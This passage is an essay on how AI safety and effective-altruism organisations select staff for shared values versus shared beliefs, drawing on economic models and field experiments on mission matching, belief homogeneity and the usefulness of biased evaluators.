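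The author deserves credit for reporting a result they didn't want. Still, a list of major problems leaves out the ones that were prevented, such as a crisis averted by an experienced finance director. Another commenter asked whether the charity had brought in the experts only once things were going wrong, when a newcomer has to work with plans and people that someone else chose. The tally is a reason to doubt that outside experts are an easy remedy, but it can't show what would have happened if the charity had hired them from the start.

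Part of the disagreement comes from confusing two kinds of alignment, agreement with an organisation's purpose and agreement with effective altruism. The two are nearly the same for the Centre for Effective Altruism, but a campaigner elsewhere may care passionately about farm animals and think the movement's method of comparing causes is pointless. Employers who look for signs of effective altruism will also select for social class, friends and style of thinking, which most of them don't want to do.

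How an employer tests for mission also affects which risk estimates it selects for. An AI safety organisation that asks whether candidates are effective altruists could reject an engineer who puts the risk at 50% but dislikes the movement, and hire one who puts it at 1% but attends all its conferences. Asking whether they want to make AI safer would be fairer to both.

Carla Zoe Cremer, writing as CarlaZoeC, made a deeper objection in *Objections to Value-Alignment between Effective Altruists*. She accepts that people who agree work together efficiently, but argues that effective altruists are attempting something so uncertain that they are bound to make mistakes, and they need people who will notice them. A group selected for agreement tends to share unexamined assumptions, and its members have less reason to look for errors in them.

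If five people review a plan and each has an independent 50% chance of missing a serious flaw, all five will miss it about 3% of the time. If they share the same blind spot, so that either all of them miss the flaw or none do, they will all miss it 50% of the time, and adding a sixth reviewer with the same blind spot wouldn't help.

Cremer based her account on her experience of the movement between 2015 and 2020, and admitted that she didn't know how strongly the mechanism operated there. Her best evidence is that other members told her they had similar worries and kept quiet for fear of losing respect or funding. People who shared her concerns were more likely to confide in her, so this doesn't show how common those concerns were. But if even a few people with useful criticisms stay silent, their organisation loses part of the benefit of hiring them.

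Defenders of value alignment worry about people who serve themselves, and colleagues who want the same outcome are a check on them. Cremer worries about honest mistakes shared by a whole group, which a colleague with different beliefs could catch. An AI safety organisation can have both checks if it hires people who badly want to prevent a catastrophe but disagree about how likely one is. The security engineer who puts the risk at 1% would be useful there if she applied and felt free to explain her low estimate.

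## The economics of matching workers to an organisation's mission

An employer who tests candidates for commitment hopes to get harder work from them, or the same work for less money. Economists have studied what employers gain and lose from *mission matching*, which means pairing workers with organisations whose purpose they share, mostly in schools, hospitals and government. Sharing a purpose is different from sharing a belief about the facts. A smaller body of theory covers employers who want staff to agree with them about what works, or who do better with biased staff.

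### How a shared purpose can replace part of a bonus

Besley and Ghatak (2005), in *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents*, model an employer who hires one worker for a project that either succeeds or fails. The probability of success equals the worker's effort, e. Effort costs the worker e²/2, so each extra unit is harder than the one before. Success is worth π to the employer and θ to a worker who shares the mission, but nothing in itself to a worker who cares only about money. The employer can't observe effort, so it pays a fixed wage, w, and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds.

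worker's payoff = w + e(b + θ) − e²/2

The worker adds effort until a little more would cost her as much as it brings in, which happens at e = b + θ. The employer knows this and chooses the bonus that gives it the highest payoff:

employer's payoff = (π − b)(b + θ) − w

A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer with less of the benefit. The best bonus for the employer is b = (π − θ)/2, where π is the value of success to the employer and θ is its value to the worker. The worker's effort is then (π + θ)/2. If success matters more to the worker than to the employer, the best bonus is zero.

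These formulas hold only if π + θ is below 1, because effort is a probability. The worker must have no savings, so that the employer can't fine her for failure, and no much better job to go to. The employer must also be able to tell exactly who shares the mission, which is a strong assumption when candidates can pay for coaching.

In this example, π is 0.7 and the fixed wage is close to zero. The table compares a worker who cares only about money with one whose θ is 0.2, first when neither has a good alternative and then when both have an outside offer worth 0.2.

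| Worker | Outside offer | Bonus | Effort | Employer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cares only about money | Poor | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.12 |
| Shares the mission | Poor | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Cares only about money | Good | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.04 |
| Shares the mission | Good | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.17 |

When outside offers are poor, a worker who shares the employer's mission works harder for a smaller bonus than one who doesn't. When outside offers are good, both workers make the same effort, because the employer has to make the job as attractive to each of them as the alternative. The employer then gains from hiring the committed worker only by paying them less. Good engineers have excellent offers, so if the model applies to AI companies, hiring committed engineers should mainly save the companies money.

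θ is not a forecast. In AI safety, though, it probably depends on how likely a worker thinks a catastrophe is as well as how bad she thinks it would be, so someone with a low risk estimate can still have a high θ. But among people who think extinction equally bad, those with higher estimates have a higher θ. An employer who screened only for motivation would therefore tend to pick people with higher risk estimates, even if it never asked about them.

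### What committed staff can cost

In Besley and Ghatak's model, a profit-seeking employer will adopt any change that raises π, the value of success to the employer. An employer with committed staff gains only if the change raises π + θ, where θ is the value that staff themselves place on success. Suppose a new method would raise π from 0.7 to 0.8 but reduce θ from 0.2 to 0.05, because staff dislike it. The total would fall from 0.9 to 0.85, so the employer does better to refuse the method. Besley and Ghatak offer this as a reason why public bureaucracies resist innovation. A research group whose members joined to pursue one approach to AI safety might be slow to give it up for the same reason.

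Committed staff can also lose their motivation when the mission changes. A new leader with different aims inherits people who joined for the old ones, and effort falls until enough of them have left. Donors who attach conditions to their money can have a similar effect. Besley and Ghatak also consider employers who can adjust the mission to suit the worker. In their example, the best choice is halfway between the mission the employer wants and the one the worker wants, so hiring committed people can change an organisation's purpose.

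Variety between organisations reduces some of these problems. Besley and Ghatak argue that if schools could choose their own missions, each would attract teachers who believed in its approach, and all would be more productive than under a single compromise mission set by government. They concede that this could divide society into groups that find it hard to cooperate.

### Working for a candidate one opposes

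People usually choose their employers, so comparing committed and uncommitted staff can't isolate the effect of commitment. Carpenter and Gong (2013), in *Motivating Agents*, solved this by assigning people to missions at random. During the 2012 US presidential election, they surveyed students about their politics and began bringing them into a laboratory about two weeks later. Each of the 207 participants had 15 minutes to address and fill envelopes with letters to independent voters in Ohio, for either Barack Obama's or Mitt Romney's campaign. Everyone received $20, and about half also received 50 cents or a dollar per letter.

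| Assigned to | Letters with flat pay | Letters with payment per letter |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred candidate | 14.65 | 16.57 |
| Opposed candidate | 6.33 | 11.75 |

Across both kinds of pay, students working for their own side completed 72% more letters than those working for the other side. Much of the difference came from students who refused to work. About a third of those assigned to the other side completed no letters, compared with one of the 104 who worked for their own. Among students who did some work, working for their own side raised output by only 19%. Payment per letter had a much larger effect on students working for the other side, which is consistent with Besley and Ghatak's model.

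An AI safety organisation is more likely to interview people who are indifferent to its mission than people who want it to fail. To identify students with weak preferences, Carpenter and Gong let everyone divide $100 between themselves and a campaign, and classed those who gave nothing as indifferent. Compared with this group, students working for their own candidate produced 27% more letters, and those working for the other candidate produced 43% fewer. These figures are less reliable than the 72%, because the experimenters couldn't assign indifference at random. If they are roughly right, an employer gains more by keeping out opponents than by choosing enthusiasts over people who don't much care, and an engineer who puts the chance of extinction at 1% but wants AI systems to be safer is not an opponent.

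Other experiments give conflicting results on whether a closer match helps. In *Job Mission as a Substitute for Monetary Incentives*, workers matched to a mission made no more effort than workers assigned one at random, even among participants selected for motivation. A prosocial mission did let employers spend less on incentives, but a better match brought no further gain. *What drives motivated agents* reports that workers care mostly about whether the employer shares their mission. These findings are consistent with Carpenter and Gong's if people work about equally hard for any good cause but much less hard for one they think harmful.

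### Whether better pay and prospects put off committed people

Some people in AI safety worry that high pay and prestige now attract applicants who don't care about the mission. Zambia's government had a similar worry in 2010, when it created a civil service post for rural health workers. In *Losing Prosociality in the Quest for Talent*, Ashraf, Bandiera and colleagues (2020) tested this concern by varying the recruitment posters across 48 districts. Posters in half the districts emphasised the chance of a career as a nurse or clinical officer, while those in the other half emphasised serving the community. The recruits all trained together for a year and received the same information about careers, so later differences in performance should reflect who applied and was hired.

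The career posters attracted applicants with better exam results. These applicants were also somewhat less *prosocial* (motivated to help others), averaging 2.34, compared with 2.51 in the other districts. A difference of that size could easily be due to chance (p = 0.24). But the people the selection panels chose averaged 2.55 in both groups. Over 18 months, the health workers recruited with the career posters made 29% more household visits. In the areas they served, the share of young children who were underweight was 25% lower.

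The panels achieved this while giving more weight to skill than to prosociality. Having one of the three best exam scores raised an applicant's chance of selection by 15 to 19 percentage points, while being among the three most prosocial raised it by three to seven. Ashraf and colleagues explain that very able people could do better elsewhere, so those who still apply for a modest village job must care a lot about helping. A career ladder attracts more of these people, but also attracts less able applicants who care less about helping. A panel that hires the most able applicants avoids most of the people who care less.

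This gives some support to the view that a programme such as MATS can choose for ability and still get committed people. But the argument works only if able people give something up by applying. When an excellent engineer wants to join a safety nonprofit that pays much less than industry, that is some evidence of commitment. The same engineer's interest tells an AI company little if it pays as well as its competitors, so the company has more reason to test for commitment directly. MATS used the same logic in 2023, when it deliberately paid less than an industry internship.

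The measure of prosociality was also crude. It combined a question about whether applicants expected to stay in the community with a picture test of how closely they identified with it, and applicants could guess the best answers to both. The better performance of the recruits attracted by career prospects is stronger evidence, though the traits that Ashraf and colleagues measured explained less than half of their advantage.

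In *Strengthening State Capabilities*, Dal Bó, Finan and Rossi (2013) studied the effect of pay in a Mexican government recruitment drive that announced different salaries at randomly chosen sites and then made job offers at random. The sample was 1,920 people in 106 localities, according to J-PAL's *The Role of Financial Incentives in Recruiting Public Sector Employees*. Higher salaries attracted applicants who had higher IQs and were no less inclined towards public service. Dal Bó and colleagues estimated the elasticity of labour supply at about 2, so offering 10% more pay would increase the number of people willing to take the job by about 20%.

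In an experiment by Erika Deserranno, cited by Ashraf and colleagues, the expectation of higher earnings discouraged prosocial people from applying for a job with a nongovernmental organisation. The job combined health promotion with selling products, so the promise of good earnings may have made it look more commercial. Applicants also learn what kind of job it is from how an employer advertises the pay.

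### Officials who serve the other party's president

Most American civil servants keep their jobs when a president from another party takes office. Spenkuch, Teso and Xu (2023), in *Ideology and Performance in Public Organizations*, used this to study what happens when an organisation's mission changes but its staff stay. They linked federal personnel records to voter registration records, which let them compare the same procurement officers under presidents of their own party and the other party. The data covered more than 15,000 officers and about 1.08 million contracts.

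Overruns averaged 18.6% of a contract's original value, counting the more than three-quarters of contracts that had none. When the officer belonged to the other party, the overrun was larger by about 1% of the original value, or roughly 6% of the average overrun. The effect was mostly in contracts worth at least $25,000, where it came to 1.8% of the value. Complex contracts under these officers were also more likely to run late. Spenkuch and colleagues found no sign that these officers had heavier workloads or harder contracts. In a large survey, federal staff reported more effort and a stronger attachment to their organisation's mission when their own party held the White House.

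This effect is far smaller than the one in the letter experiment. A student could refuse to help Romney for 15 minutes and still collect $20, whereas a procurement officer has a career to protect and buys many things that have little to do with politics. Party membership is also a rough guide to whether someone shares the mission of, say, the Department of Agriculture. In procurement, at least, a 6% increase in overruns seems a fairly small drawback of a civil service that mostly ignores party when it hires.

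### Why managers hire people who agree with them

A worker can share an employer's purpose completely and still disagree about how to achieve it. Eric Van den Steen, an economist at Harvard Business School, studied this kind of disagreement in *On the Origin of Shared Beliefs (and Corporate Culture)* (2010). In his theory, people start with different views about what works, and they can still disagree when they know each other's views because each thinks the other is mistaken.

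Suppose that only one of two methods, A and B, will work, and a manager is 80% sure it is A. The right choice is worth 100 and the wrong one nothing. The employee makes the choice and will pick the method they believe in, so the manager expects 80 from a believer in A and 20 from a believer in B. The manager therefore has a strong reason to hire the believer in A, even if both candidates are equally able and care equally about the result. An outsider who thought A and B equally likely to work would expect 50 from either candidate.

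Employees choose employers in the same way. Someone who believes in B expects a company run by believers in A to fail, and would rather work elsewhere. If half the population believed in each method, two randomly chosen people would agree half of the time, but two people from the same company would agree much more often. Colleagues' beliefs then become more alike because they learn from the same projects. In Van den Steen's theory, beliefs should be most uniform in companies where employees make important decisions, and in older and more successful companies.

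Van den Steen's *Culture Clash* (2010) argues that when people in an organisation agree, managers delegate more and monitor less, and people coordinate faster and put more effort into carrying out plans they believe in. But they also experiment less and gather less information.

To see why, suppose that in the example above a test would show for certain which method works. If the manager has hired someone who agrees, the test raises the manager's expected result from 80 to 100, so it is worth up to 20. If the employee believes in B and has the final say, the manager expects only 20 without the test and 100 with it, because the employee would then choose the method that works. The test is now worth up to 80 to the manager. A test that costs 50 would therefore go ahead in the divided organisation but not in the united one. If the manager is wrong about A, only the divided organisation finds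 out before spending its money on a method.

A manager can select for agreement without disliking dissenters, because the manager sincerely expects better results from people who agree. Similarly, a safety researcher who puts the risk at 50% may expect someone who puts it at 1% to choose unimportant projects. The field as a whole still tests both A and B if people at some organisations believe in A and people at others believe in B. But if nearly all the founders come from the same circle and believe in A, each can hire people who agree, and few organisations will have anyone who believes in B.

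### When an employer does better with biased staff

In *The Motivation and Bias of Bureaucrats* (2007), the economist Canice Prendergast argues that some employers should want biased staff. He considers officials such as social workers and police officers, whose employers can't easily pay them for good decisions. Investigating a case before deciding it is hard work, and officials with no strong feelings about the outcome won't do enough of it. Officials who care too much about one side will work harder, so the employer accepts some biased decisions in exchange for better information.

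The most useful direction of bias in a worker depends on the job. A hospital gains from nurses who are devoted to their patients, because patients and the public both want patients to recover. A police force may gain from officers who are hostile to suspects, because guilty suspects want the police to make a mistake.

A similar argument could apply to people who test AI systems for dangerous flaws. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 10 of 100 systems have such a flaw, and that a neutral evaluator and a worried one both test them. The worried evaluator searches harder but is quicker to see danger.

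| | Neutral evaluator | Worried evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous flaws found | 4 of 10 | 6 of 10 |
| False alarms among 90 safe systems | 5 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are real | 44% | 38% |
| Flawed systems among those cleared | 6.6% | 4.8% |

The worried evaluator finds two more flaws and raises five more false alarms. An employer should prefer her if missing a flaw is more than two and a half times as bad as a false alarm, which seems likely if the flaw could kill people. Outsiders should give each of her alarms a little less weight, but they can be more confident in the systems she clears.

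The results depend heavily on who checks her work. A colleague with the same bias will probably accept most of the false alarms. Suppose instead that a sceptic who is keen to disprove the alarms examines all 16, correctly rejecting eight false ones but wrongly rejecting one real one. Five real flaws and two false alarms remain, so she and the sceptic together find more flaws than the neutral evaluator and raise fewer false alarms. Courts use a similar method when they hear from both prosecution and defence.

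Employers can't rely on self-selection to bring them the bias they want. In Prendergast's theory, jobs that involve making decisions about other people appeal most to those with strong feelings in either direction, because both groups want to influence the decisions. A police force could attract people who hate criminals and people who want to let them off. An organisation that tests AI systems might attract some people who are desperate to find danger and others who are keen to show there isn't any, so it would have some reason to ask about applicants' views.

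### How far this applies to research

Letters, household visits and cost overruns are easy to measure, which is partly why Spenkuch and colleagues chose to study procurement. AI safety research is much harder to measure, so applying these results to it is an inference.

The case for hiring people who care about the mission should be stronger in research. An employer can't pay a bonus for success if nobody can recognise it for ten years. Without a bonus, effort in Besley and Ghatak's model equals θ, so the worker who shares the mission supplies 0.2 and the other supplies nothing. Real researchers are also motivated by curiosity and reputation, so the difference would be smaller. An employer could pay for something it can count, such as papers, but researchers would then have less reason to spend a month checking a finished paper for mistakes. Commitment may also influence which jobs young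 researchers take later, as Lermen's defenders argued about MATS.

The case for hiring people who agree about the facts should be weaker for a research organisation than for a company that makes shoes. The shoe company can tolerate little curiosity about rival methods if its own method sells shoes. A research organisation exists to gather information, and Van den Steen expects people who agree to gather less of it. Yet researchers often choose their own questions, and managers most want agreement from people who have that freedom. MATS mentors, who choose their own fellows, are in much the same position as those managers. Preferring fellows who agree with them could be reasonable for each project and still leave the field with too few people who would test its assumptions.

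A rough calculation illustrates the difference between shared values and shared beliefs. Suppose an indifferent group writes 10 papers a year and a committed one writes 12.7, using Carpenter and Gong's 27% as a guess at the effect of commitment. Suppose also that 30% of drafts contain serious errors, and that colleagues who share the author's beliefs correct 30% of those errors, while colleagues with different beliefs correct 60%.

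| Group | Sound papers | Flawed papers |
|---|---|---|
| Committed, same beliefs | 10.0 | 2.7 |
| Indifferent, different beliefs | 8.8 | 1.2 |
| Committed, different beliefs | 11.2 | 1.5 |

If employers could choose only between the first two groups, the first would be better only if a flawed paper does less than about 84% as much harm as a sound one does good. A flawed paper that persuades a company to release a dangerous system could easily do more harm than that. The third group does better than the first on both counts.

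The advantage of the third group is probably smaller in practice, because people who disagree coordinate more slowly and put less effort into plans they think are wrong. Committed sceptics may also be hard to find, though an employer can test for commitment without requiring a high risk estimate, as Anthropic does with its question about its shares.

Van den Steen's theory also suggests a way to test for selection on beliefs in AI safety. If managers hire people who agree with them, risk estimates should vary less within organisations than between them, especially where junior researchers choose their own projects. Researchers could check this with an anonymous survey that records each person's employer. They would need to survey new staff in their first week, before shared experience at work could make their beliefs more alike.
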